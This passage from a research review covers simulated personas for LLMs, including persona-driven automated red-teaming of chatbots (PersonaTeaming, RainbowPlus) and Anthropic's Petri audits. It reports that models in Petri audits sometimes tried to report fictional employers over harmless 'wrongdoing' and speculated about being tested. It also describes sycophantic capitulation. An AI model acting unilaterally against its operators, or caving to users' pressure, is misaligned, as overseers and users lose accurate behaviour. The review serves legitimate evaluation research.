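Paglieri and colleagues' evolved generators reached a coverage of 0.82, close to Qwen3-4B's 0.80, but the two figures measure different things. The first is for how well personas written to spread out along only two or three axes filled that space. Qwen3-4B's personas were random combinations, compared with real people in 44 dimensions. The models playing the personas also differed.

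Coverage measured on a few averaged scores can be high even when the personas have collapsed into a few types. Suppose a model produces only nine types of people, who score 1, 3 or 5 on each of two axes. Circles with a radius of 1 around these nine points cover 79% of the square of possible scores, however many personas share each point.

In the closest comparison, a Big Five test, 100 evolved personas covered 62.9% of the range of 1,000 people, Nemotron's personas covered 51.5%, and personas that consisted only of a name covered 28.1%. The setup was the same for all three, so the descriptions made the difference. This qualifies the claim that collapse is a property of the model, since better-written personas can cover more of the human range even if adding more of the same kind can't. The evolved program also kept a coverage of 0.75 to 0.81 on its own questionnaires when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite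 or Qwen 3.5 replaced Gemma 3. But Paglieri and colleagues did not measure intrinsic dimension, so their personas may still be much simpler than people.

### Details that a model invents

A set of personas can also be flawed before a model plays any of them. Li and colleagues generated about a million personas, and once these contained enough model-written detail, Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted left in the same way, and answers to general opinion surveys also differed from those of real Americans.

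If a model tends to give personas a fulfilling job, a love of nature and an interest in community projects, each detail is believable, but the simulated population will have fewer bitter, bored or struggling people than the real one. Li and colleagues found that the added text was unusually positive.

A larger sample doesn't correct this kind of error. With 1,000 personas per state, random variation moves a vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, and adding personas would reduce that. But if the invented details shift the vote share ten points to the left, it stays ten points off at any sample size. Li and colleagues therefore call for a systematic science of persona generation, supported by institutions as well as better methods.

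### Richer profiles as a repair

If invented details are the problem, researchers can collect real ones. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 124 Americans a two-hour, 141-question survey. Their method, SCOPE, builds a persona from some of a person's answers (demographics, personality, habits and life story). They then test whether a model given that persona can predict the person's other answers.

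Similarity in age, race, income and other demographics explained less than 2% of the variation in how similar two participants' answers were. When GPT-4o received only the demographics, the correlation between demographic similarity and answer similarity doubled, so demographics explained about 7% of the variation. This exaggeration was clearest among the 18 Asian participants. Demographic similarity did not predict how similar their own answers were (a correlation of −0.004), but it did predict how similar their personas' answers were (0.216). When GPT-4o received the full profiles, the correlation across all participants was 6% weaker than in the human data.

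The gain in predicting individuals was smaller. The average correlation between a persona's answers and the real person's answers rose from 0.624 with demographics to 0.667 with the full profile, and exact matches rose from 35% to 40%. When a model invented the personality and life story from partial information, exact matches were higher still, at 43%, but the correlation was lower, at 0.608. A model may get more exact matches by choosing common answers, which doesn't help simulate unusual people.

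Venkit and colleagues' outside test has the same weakness. On 441 questions from existing surveys, a persona scored a point if it chose the most common answer in its demographic group, so a persona that faithfully held a minority view would be marked wrong. SCOPE personas scored 58%, compared with 50% for Nemotron's persona descriptions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPPERSONA*, used a cheaper method that needs no survey. They extracted a tree of about 8,500 attributes from chatbot conversations. For each persona, the program draws facts such as age, occupation and location from tables, so the model can't default to the kinds of people it generates most often. The program then selects around 200 attributes, half of them closely related to the persona's core traits and the rest less so, and the model fills in the values one by one.

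The personas answered six questions from the World Values Survey as citizens of six countries. Wang and colleagues compared their answers with those of real citizens using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the United States, the statistic fell from 0.58 with a prompt that gave little more than a nationality to 0.33 with these personas. This is compatible with the findings of Li and colleagues, who started from census personas, because invented detail can improve on almost no information and still make a well-grounded persona worse. The Big Five results, which showed a smaller improvement, deserve less weight because DeepPersona's reported figures for Argentina and India are identical to three decimals.

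More detail did not always help. DeepPersona's quality peaked at 200 to 250 attributes and declined at 300, although this test scored personalised advice rather than similarity to real people. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that adding education, decision style and background to personas reduced the average distance between their internal representations in one model from 14.38 to 5.90. In marketing tasks, personas with only an age and a gender predicted behaviour with 62% accuracy, compared with 53% for customer profiles written by a model and 51% for profiles written by experts.

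Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that choosing the right attributes matters more than adding many. SCOPE's results suggest that the source of the details also matters. SCOPE's profiles contained what particular people had said about themselves, while the experts' profiles described a brand's ideal customer, who may not resemble any actual buyer.

Tests of SCOPE and DeepPersona have not shown that richer profiles prevent persona collapse. Venkit and colleagues tested how well SCOPE's personas predict known people and typical answers. For DeepPersona, Wang and colleagues compared distributions of answers and had a model rate how distinctive the descriptions were, but a distinctive description can still produce ordinary behaviour. Profiles of real people also cover only those who took part. A random sample of 124 people has about a 12% chance of including anyone with a trait found in one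 in 1,000, so a tester who needs such a person would have to recruit one deliberately or write the persona by hand.

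## Persona sets chosen to make a model's ideas more varied

Personas can also help with brainstorming, where people want many different ideas and usually don't care whether the ideas come from realistic people. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of five personas chosen to resemble as many members of a large pool as possible with sets of five chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The second kind of set produced more varied answers, even though its personas resembled almost nobody in the pool.

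### How similar a model's answers are

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They sent 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models, when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

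These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, so they score much higher than answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that same-request pairs with different ideas, such as one answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

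It is also unclear how much more varied people's ideas would be than a model's. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 80.5% of 750 model-written metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers to compare with the model-written ones but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

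Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, makes its ideas only a little more varied. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model gives most of the probability to a few good continuations and ranks many other good ones far lower, among nonsense. A higher temperature makes both the neglected good continuations and the nonsense more likely. A persona instead changes which continuations are probable.

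### Close to everyone or far from each other

Moon and colleagues started with a pool of 997 personas. One is Yuki Tanaka, a 39-year-old manufacturing manager in Detroit who takes salsa lessons. They measured the distance between any two personas by comparing embeddings of their descriptions.

The pool of 997 personas is less varied than its size suggests, with a Vendi score of 10.4. This score estimates how many truly distinct items a collection contains, ranging from 1 if all the items are identical to the total number of items if they have nothing in common.

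The covering rule chooses five personas so that most of the pool is close to at least one of them. For a chosen set $S$, a pool of $N$ personas and a radius $r$, the share of the pool that $S$ covers is

$$F_{\text{cov}}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\min_{p\in S}d(p_i,p)\le r\right].$$

The program finds the smallest radius at which some set of five covers 90% of the pool. It then picks the five that cover the most at that radius.

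The spread-out rule ignores everyone who isn't chosen. It maximises the distance between the two most similar members of the set:

$$F_{\text{disp}}(S)=\min_{\substack{p,p'\in S\\p\ne p'}}d(p,p').$$

Suppose six personas are at positions 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 20 on a line, and we want to choose two. Under the covering rule, those two must cover five of the six.

| Rule | Chosen personas | Distance between them | Personas within 1 of a chosen one |
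|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | 2 and 7 (or 2 and 8) | 5 (or 6) | 5 of 6 |
| Spread-out | 1 and 20 | 19 | 3 of 6 |

The covering rule leaves out the persona at 20. If it had to cover all six, it would select 3 and 20, and the radius would grow from 1 to 5. With a target of 90%, the rule can leave out the most isolated tenth of the pool, which is likely to include someone like Doreen. Moon and colleagues' measure counts people rather than types, so a common type contributes more than a rare one.

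There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five personas from 997. The program doesn't need to try them all, because the best radius and the best smallest distance must each equal one of the roughly 500,000 distances between pairs. For the spread-out rule, it links pairs of personas, starting with the most distant, and stops as soon as five personas are all linked to each other.

### Writing new personas

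Both rules can choose only from the people in the pool, so Moon and colleagues also tried two ways of adding to it.

Uniform-Coverage MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling through a long chain of random steps) is meant to spread personas evenly across the space of embeddings. The program divides this space into cells of equal area. At each step it picks one of the cells it has already reached, all with the same probability, so it picks crowded cells no more often than sparse ones. A language model then proposes a new persona. If the proposal falls in the chosen cell, a standard acceptance rule decides whether it replaces the current persona there. If it falls in an empty cell, the program adds that cell to those it can pick from.

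This method expanded the pool to 8,553 personas and raised the share of occupied cells in a 1,024-cell grid from 62.3% to 96.5%. One new persona is Elias Thorne, a divorced researcher in Edinburgh who specialises in obscure nineteenth-century poetry.

In theory, the program eventually finds every cell the language model can reach, but this can take a long time. If each fresh proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in a particular cell, there is still a 37% chance that 10,000 fresh proposals will all miss it.

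The other method evolves personas towards the empty edges of the space. In each round, the program repeatedly draws five personas at random and keeps up to two as parents, choosing the one farthest from its nearest neighbour and the one in the sparsest region. A language model writes feedback on how each parent could become more unusual, then uses it to rewrite the parent. If the new persona passes validity checks, it joins the pool when it either beats its parent on both measures by a set margin or ranks in the top quarter of the pool on both. The pool grew to 1,869 personas, from which the spread-out rule chose the final five.

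Neither method looks at the task that the personas will later perform, so the same five can serve for any task.

### Whom the five personas cover

At the radius chosen for the original pool, the covering set covered 90.1% of the pool and a random set covered 58.9%. The spread-out set covered only 0.5%, or five of the 997 people, and those five were its own personas.

The evolved set reached 0.002, or two people, so at least three of its five members are new. The smallest distance between two chosen personas was 24.42 in the evolved set, 20.98 in the spread-out set and 13.67 in the random set. It was 10.52 in the covering set, because personas who resemble many others tend to resemble each other.

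Adding thousands of personas with MCMC hardly helped the covering rule, because there is a limit to how much five personas can cover, however many candidates there are. The five it chose from the larger pool covered 0.905 of the original pool.

### Effect on the answers

The main test was the Alternative Uses Task, a psychological test of creativity that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork or a tin can. For each object, the language model Gemma 4 gave five uses as each of five personas, for a total of 25. Without personas, it answered five separate times. The diversity score is the size of the convex hull around the embeddings of the valid uses, after they are reduced to five dimensions.

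Moon and colleagues also used five requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, with 50 answers to each. For these answers, the table gives the average similarity, the Vendi score and a judge model's quality rating from 1 to 5. The MCMC row uses the spread-out rule on the enlarged pool, not the covering set from the previous paragraphs.

| Personas | Diversity of uses | Similarity of answers | Vendi score | Quality |
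|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 0.946 | 1.39 | 4.84 |
| Random | 1.54 | 0.864 | 2.17 | 4.43 |
| Covering | 1.50 | 0.866 | 2.07 | 4.38 |
| Spread-out | 1.96 | 0.840 | 2.40 | 4.13 |
| MCMC, spread-out | 2.21 | 0.839 | 2.39 | 4.23 |
| Evolved, spread-out | 2.53 | 0.798 | 2.81 | 3.48 |

The evolved personas raised the diversity of uses by 78.8%. The covering set raised it by about 6%, another covering set based on a different distance by about 11%, and random personas by 8.7%. The differences between these last three are within the noise. On the open-ended requests, covering personas increased the Vendi score by about half, but random ones did slightly better. Covering sets do make a model's answers more varied, but apparently only because they contain several different personas, since choosing those personas to represent the pool had no measurable benefit.

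Replacing the covering rule with the spread-out rule increased the average distance between answers in all six matched comparisons on both tasks. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation between the spread of the personas and the spread of the answers was 0.55 on the open-ended requests and 0.40 on the uses, though the interval for the second includes zero. The error margins reflect only variation among repeated answers from the same personas, so another random set of five might have done better or worse.

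The evolved personas gave more varied answers, but their answers to the open-ended requests scored more than a point lower in quality. The size of this drop is uncertain, because the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with those of human raters, compared with 0.62 between two halves of the human panel. On the Alternative Uses Task, usefulness fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.08.

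Personas made little difference on a third task, which asks for ten unrelated nouns. The random, covering, spread-out and evolved sets all scored within about a point of the model's 89.1 without personas. That score was already better than 96% of people's, so there was little room for improvement.

If the only goal is more varied uses for a fork, improving the prompt works better than using personas. A prompt that explained what makes a use creative scored 5.15 without personas. Adding the evolved set raised the score to 6.11, and adding the plain spread-out set raised it to 6.73. Covering sets left it almost unchanged, at about 5.2.

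### What a diversity score rewards

Moon and colleagues included personas in which invented words replaced the real ones. The invented words then appeared in the model's answers, in phrases such as "shield from nasnorn rain". Before measuring diversity, they deleted these words and excluded invalid uses, which left 69% of the answers. The remaining answers still scored 3.14 for diversity, more than the evolved set, so a persona that describes nobody can produce a high score.

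A simple request for *common* uses scored 2.17, higher than the 1.42 for unusual uses without personas. With ordinary cosine distance, however, the common uses were less varied than the unusual ones, and the evolved personas' gain was smaller, about 22%.

Counting categories of use is easier to interpret. The number of categories per valid use rose from 0.29 without personas to 0.34 with the covering set and 0.43 with the evolved set, so the evolved personas produced more kinds of ideas. People's ideas were still much more varied by this measure. For the three objects with human data, five people's suggestions had 0.74 categories per use, compared with 0.41 for the evolved personas, although the convex hulls were about the same size.

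Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap with a single persona, a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery". The persona nearly tripled the number of directions in which the embeddings of metaphors varied, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but the labelling model also failed to classify many more metaphors.

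Some diversity scores measure only wording. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, measured how well a collection of texts compresses, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. They gave models 100 creative-writing requests with 100 personas, each written in a detailed and a short version. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager".

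Personas increase lexical diversity, mainly in larger models, and extra detail adds little. For DeepSeek-V3, the larger of the two main models, the compression ratio, which is lower when text is less repetitive, fell from 2.36 without personas to 2.30 with short ones and 2.27 with detailed ones. Telling the model to keep its answers about as short as a human's also lowered the ratio, to 2.29, without any persona. With Llama 3.3 70B, personas lowered the ratio slightly, but the model repeated long phrases more often.

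When the goal is coverage, a persona's details can be the reason for including it. If Doreen's persona were shortened in the same way to "a retired bus driver", the wording of her messages might be just as varied, but the test would no longer include anyone who takes warfarin.

Kambhatla and colleagues also found that when models wrote sets of instructions from personas, the sets were more repetitive than those written by people. Testers who use personas to generate test inputs may therefore get similar requests even from a long list of different personas.

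Varied personas can also produce answers that vary less. In *Beyond the Hivemind*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models to invent a persona at random and then answer as that person. The persona descriptions differed much more than the answers did. The answers' average similarity fell below 0.7 only when the researchers also changed the sampling, first discarding implausible next words and then making the rest almost equally likely.

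### When variety and coverage help each other

Output diversity can be high for a set that covers five people out of 997 or describes no people. Anyone can calculate it from the answers without knowing who wrote them or what is missing. The figure of 0.901 is meaningful only relative to the 997 personas in the pool.

The two measures are more similar when there is a complete list of valid answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use such lists to calculate the effective share of valid answers that a model gives. If a model asked to name a month chooses equally among three, it covers 25% of the 12 months, and its effective share is also 25%. If it instead says "July" 98% of the time and each of two other months 1% of the time, it still covers three months if we ask often enough, but its effective share falls to about 9%. A small sample would probably not include the two rare months, so low diversity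 can make a model seem unable to give answers that it can give.

Personas that cover more kinds of people produce more varied texts when those people would say different things and the request leaves room for those differences. Kambhatla and colleagues found that longer, more detailed requests tended to get more similar answers from detailed and short personas, with a correlation of 0.36. A request for weekend ideas probably reveals more of a persona than a form with ten fixed fields.

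Varied ideas can help fill gaps in a list of relevant people or situations. Before testing the pharmacy chatbot, a team could ask a varied set of personas what might go wrong when someone buys a painkiller, then have a pharmacist choose the plausible answers to add to the list. Lower average quality matters less here because the pharmacist reviews every idea. Moon and colleagues did not test this use. The AHA! study gives some reason to expect it to work, because crowdworkers and GPT-3 together named more kinds of harm than either did alone.

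Variety also makes repeated tests with one type of person more informative. If the model playing Doreen sends nearly the same message ten times, the ten conversations amount to little more than one test. If Doreen asks about her knee in one conversation, a headache in another and the price of ibuprofen in a third, the tester can see whether the chatbot asks about her other medicines each time.

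## Personas in red-teaming and app testing

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. People who do this for AI companies write requests that a chatbot should refuse and look for phrasings that get an answer anyway. The work is slow, and long exposure to harmful material can distress testers, so researchers have built programs in which one language model attacks another. These programs can produce thousands of attacks, but many may be nearly identical. PersonaTeaming, a method from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, is meant to vary the attacks by having the attacking model write as different people.

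### A grid of attacks

PersonaTeaming builds on a program that Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) describe in *RainbowPlus*. The program carries out a quality-diversity search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. It stores prompts in a grid, where each row is a risk category, such as self-harm, and each column is an attack style, such as role play. Each round has five steps:

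1. The program picks a stored prompt and a cell of the grid.
2. A model rewrites the prompt several times to suit that cell.
3. The program discards rewrites that share too many words with each other.
4. The target answers the remaining prompts, and a judge model estimates the probability that each answer is unsafe.
5. The program stores every prompt for which this probability exceeds 0.6.

The main score is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. The diversity score is 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU is roughly the share of one prompt's words that also appear in another, averaged over pairs of prompts.

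An earlier program kept only one prompt per cell. RainbowPlus kept every prompt that passed, and collected about 10,400 against one model instead of 100. A version of RainbowPlus that kept one prompt per cell had a diversity score of about 0.84, similar to the earlier program's. This score doesn't cover the 10,400 prompts, so we don't know how varied they were.

### Rewriting a prompt in character

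*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a persona to the rewriting step, so that the model rewrites each request as a particular person might put it. Expert personas have a profession, a motive and some skill at manipulation. They include a political strategist and a historian who reinterprets the past to challenge Western accounts. Ordinary-user personas have a detailed background, including religion, politics and wealth, but no skill at manipulation. They include a mother of two in Austin who sometimes feels isolated late at night and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh.

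The researchers wrote these four by hand. The program can also invent personas during the search:

1. A model proposes a new persona for the current prompt.
2. A judge model scores the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1 for how well each would suit this prompt. It considers their background, behaviour and skills, and whether they bring an unusual angle.
3. The program keeps the persona with the higher score. The new one wins ties, which helps to prevent one persona from staying for the whole run.

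The score is only a prediction, because it doesn't factor in whether a persona's earlier attacks worked. The program also doesn't compare a new persona with all the ones it has already used, so nothing steers it towards kinds of people it has missed. When the researchers asked for ordinary users, models tended to invent expert attackers, so the researchers had to stress in the instructions that they wanted everyday people.

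Every run starts from a public collection of harmful requests, so even the ordinary users ask for something harmful. Doreen's question about her knee would never come up because it is harmless. These personas cover a wider range of people who might misuse a chatbot, but not people like Doreen, whom it might fail.

### Results on six models

The 2025 experiments targeted only GPT-4o. Every kind of persona raised RainbowPlus's success rate, from 0.11 to between 0.13 and 0.28. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added five targets: GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table gives averages over all six models.

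| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Mother in Austin | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

Generated experts were the only personas that clearly improved both scores, although they did not raise success on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Generated users produced the most varied wording. Their small average gain in success came mostly from the two GPT models, and they did slightly worse than the baseline on both Gemini models. The two handwritten users, who had beaten the baseline on GPT-4o, fell below it on average.

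The historical revisionist persona had the highest success rate, but its diversity score was slightly below the baseline. The drop may be larger than it looks, because the scores Deng and colleagues list for the six models average 0.543, not 0.580.

Personas worked less well without the grid of risks and styles, so the grid evidently still helps when a model generates the personas. Generated experts alone scored 0.190 for success and 0.510 for diversity, and generated users alone scored 0.142 and 0.535. With Qwen2.5-72B as the target, the generated users' prompts barely differed from the originals, and diversity fell to 0.10.

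Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives make attacks succeed and its everyday details make them varied. This is plausible, but the experts also had manipulative skills that the ordinary users lacked. A clearer test would compare the same persona with and without a motive. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026), which gives attackers both an identity and explicit strategies, also reports higher success and more varied prompts.

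### Eleven practitioners write their own personas

The 2026 study also included 11 people who test generative AI in industry. Each spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten minutes using a list of risks and attack styles, and thirty minutes using personas. In the last session, they wrote personas and edited the prompts that a model produced from them.

Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with hobbies and some personal background. When they invented someone else, such as a spy who had posed as an English teacher, they focused on the character's skills. They were also more willing to pursue harmful topics through an invented character, and one said that writing "I" "felt too close". Testers may therefore be least likely to pursue harmful topics with the personas that most resemble real users.

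All the participants were surprised by what the model wrote from their own personas, and several used its suggestions as a starting point for other ideas. But one said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, not like a member of it.

Participants who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues conclude that refining prompts is more productive than writing more personas. The evidence is weak, since the study had only 11 participants and Deng and colleagues reported only the relationship that stood out. Time spent writing personas also left less time for editing. The study also measured success by the number of successful attacks, so exploiting one weakness four times counted as much as finding four different weaknesses.

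### What success rates and word overlap leave out

The success rate has the same limitation. Suppose Ana sends 100 attacks and 40 succeed, all through one weakness. Ben also sends 100 and only 10 succeed, but those 10 reveal eight weaknesses. A developer would learn more from Ben's attacks, even though Ana's success rate is four times as high.

The historical revisionist may be partly a case like Ana's. The words most typical of the baseline's successful prompts were about history, so RainbowPlus was already producing successful prompts that set requests in the past. The revisionist also moves requests into earlier eras, so much of its success may come from using the same weakness more often.

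Deng and colleagues report that generated experts raised the overall success rate by 46% but the share of rounds with at least one success by only 7%, from 0.582 to 0.622. Most of the extra successes therefore came in rounds that would probably have had at least one success anyway.

The diversity score can't fill the gap, because it compares only words. "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen?" and "I take vitamins. Can I take ibuprofen?" share six of their seven words, so they score only 0.14, but only the first involves a dangerous combination. Embeddings are less sensitive to wording, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that prompts spread out in an embedding space don't necessarily differ in attack style or risk.

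Deng and colleagues tried to isolate what made each attack work. They took a successful prompt's embedding and subtracted that of the most similar failed prompt:

$$a=\text{Em}(p_{\text{success}})-\text{Em}(p_{\text{nearest failure}}).$$

If the two prompts differ only in tone, $a$ represents the change of tone. The average distance between these differences was 0.923 for the baseline, 0.935 for generated experts and 0.980 for generated users. These gains are small and still describe the prompts, not the harm in the replies.

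Success rates from separate studies can be even harder to interpret. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. RainbowPlus has a success rate of up to 95.55% in its original paper and 15.3% in PersonaTeaming. The higher figure is for a version that kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, and the two studies also used different targets and judges.

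If a test includes only some types of attack, it can make a system look safer than it is. Let $R_c$ be the system's robustness to attack type $c$, $C$ the set of all types, and $S$ the types in the test. Then

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\;\ge\;\min_{c\in C}R_c,$$

and the two sides are equal only if $S$ includes a type that the system resists as poorly as any. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting coverage beside the success rate. For PersonaTeaming, a simple version would be the number of grid cells with at least one success, which the main results don't include.

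Deng and colleagues also advise testers to report which personas failed to produce harm. Otherwise a reader might take the results as a ranking of which groups make the best attackers. The target should be equally safe for everyone, so if it refuses a request from a strategist but grants the same request from a yoga instructor, the inconsistency is a fault in the target.

### Counting bugs and features in apps

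Software testers can count distinct bugs, which brings them closer to measuring coverage. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (Yu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gave a model nine personas based on the habits of human app testers. Some work methodically, others jump around, and some type long or invalid text. Across 15 apps, each persona found an average of 3.4 functional bugs, hardly more than the three found without a persona. But different personas found different bugs, 11 in total. For example, only one persona, a methodical one, discovered that changing the type of a switched-off alarm made the alarm impossible to reopen or delete.

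Nine personas also had more attempts than one agent without a persona. Yu and colleagues made a fairer comparison for crashes by running that agent nine times, and the personas still found considerably more crashes. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations. Repeating the same conversations soon stopped revealing failures in new tasks, while steering the simulated user towards a different reply partway through revealed more.

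The nine personas leave out rare combinations of testing habits. Yu and colleagues found 18 possible combinations and dropped the nine that each appeared in less than 1% of 1,500 real test sessions.

In *Towards Comprehensive Mobile Application Testing for User-centric Feature Coverage*, Son, Ren and colleagues (2026) started with a list of features that users care about. They collected the app-store descriptions and 5,000 reviews of ten popular apps, including Discord and Dropbox, and removed complaints that an app tester couldn't check, such as those about prices or late parcels. This left 3,012 features, 85% of them from negative reviews. The complaint "Cannot add items to the cart" became the feature "adding items to the cart". Feature coverage is the share of listed features that a judge model matches to the generated tests. The judge agreed with a human check on 93 of 100 pairs.

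The system first sends an agent through the app, screen by screen. A model then turns the record into short journeys, each with a user's goal and the steps to reach it. The model is then given 16 random journeys and a persona, and writes reviews as that person. Combining journeys lets a review cover a whole purchase, from searching for a product to filling a cart and trying to pay, which no single journey contains. The personas come from reviews of a different app, so they can't reveal the features on the list.

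The system covered 64.1% of the features, compared with 40.3% for DroidAgent, an earlier tool. It also produced far more tests. With 2,056 tests each, the results were:

| Method | Features covered |
|---|---|
| DroidAgent | 40.3% |
| New system, only screens DroidAgent visited | 45.9% |
| New system, no personas or example reviews | 50.1% |
| New system, example reviews only | 54.2% |
| New system, personas only | 54.2% |
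| New system, personas and example reviews | 58.0% |

Personas added about four points, with or without the examples. Better exploration mattered more. The full system led DroidAgent by 17.7 points, but about 12 of those points disappeared when it could use only the same screens as DroidAgent. The size of the lead also depends on the judge, and was 7.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.8% coverage versus 39.3%).

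These simulated users write about what an agent has already seen in the app and never operate it themselves. A feature counts as covered if a test describes it, whether or not the app handles it well. The system missed 1,081 features, including many that only appear after closing and reopening the app. It also tended to overlook aggressive subscription offers, which real users complained about, because the agent dismissed them as a normal part of using an app. The list of features also has gaps, since people who never write reviews add nothing to it.

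### Counting clusters of failures

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) measured how many kinds of failure a method finds. Researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich developed the method it presents, which describes each test by its content, its style (such as polite or slangy) and any disturbance (such as a missing word or an "um"), but doesn't use personas. An evolutionary search then recombines the tests that came closest to making the target fail. STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures as other methods on average, and up to 4.3 times.

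The researchers then pooled the failures from all methods and grouped similar ones into clusters. A method's coverage is

$$\frac{\text{clusters containing at least one of its failures}}{\text{all clusters}}.$$

The table shows safety test results for six models. ASTRAL is an earlier tool that works through combinations of risk categories and writing styles.

| Target | STELLAR | Random search | ASTRAL |
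|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 91% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 56% |

Random search found fewer failures than STELLAR on every model but covered more clusters on four of the six. STELLAR covered slightly more clusters only on GPT-5-Chat, the hardest of the six to make fail. A search that builds on its successes can keep returning to the same area, while random tests are spread more widely.

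These clusters group the test questions, so one weakness can account for several clusters if testers find it with different questions. The total also includes only failures that at least one method found, so a kind of failure that every method missed doesn't lower any method's score, just as an unlisted type of person doesn't lower a persona set's coverage.

Sorokin and colleagues instead clustered the answers of BMW's in-car navigation assistant, read 100 failures from each cluster and identified nine types of failure. An expert who had tested such systems for seven years had never seen two of these types when testing this assistant. In one, a disturbance in the driver's request made the assistant misread a place name. In the other, the assistant gave the driver technical instructions about search filters.

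Testers of the pharmacy chatbot could do the same with its bad replies. A pharmacist might sort the replies into types, such as failing to ask about other medicines, giving a wrong dose, or missing a warning sign. The testers could then count how many types each set of personas exposed.

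## Petri: simulated users in audits before a model's release

PersonaTeaming evaluates a target's answer to a single message. Some failures appear only later in a conversation, such as when a chatbot corrects a user's mistake and then gives in after the third complaint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) to look for such failures before releasing a model. It made the tool public in October 2025. In a Petri audit, one model plays the user for many turns and invents the surroundings, such as files, emails and the output of software tools.

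### One audit, step by step

An audit starts with a seed, a written instruction that describes a situation to test. This invented one tests for sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to please users instead of telling them the truth:

> Play a retired baker who wants to open a café and asks for feedback on her budget. The budget counts the same £12,000 of catering income twice. If the target points this out, object, and mention how much the café means to you. See whether the target withdraws the criticism.

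A model called the auditor reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot), then the baker's opening message. If the target asks to open the budget, the auditor makes up a spreadsheet.

If the target notices the double counting, the auditor, playing the baker, might reply that her brother-in-law is an accountant and was happy with the figures. If the target stands by its criticism, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another reply, such as saying that she has already signed the lease. A judge model then scores the transcript on sycophancy, deception and other dimensions, and researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

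Rolling back the conversation helps to find failures, but if a target gives in only on the fourth attempt, it wouldn't necessarily fail a quarter of real bakers.

### Early results and later versions

Anthropic first ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. However, Anthropic warned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison.

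In some audits, the target worked for a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing. The transcripts also showed, as the scores could not, that models sometimes tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. If so, an auditor can provoke a behaviour just by writing a scene that resembles the start of such a story.

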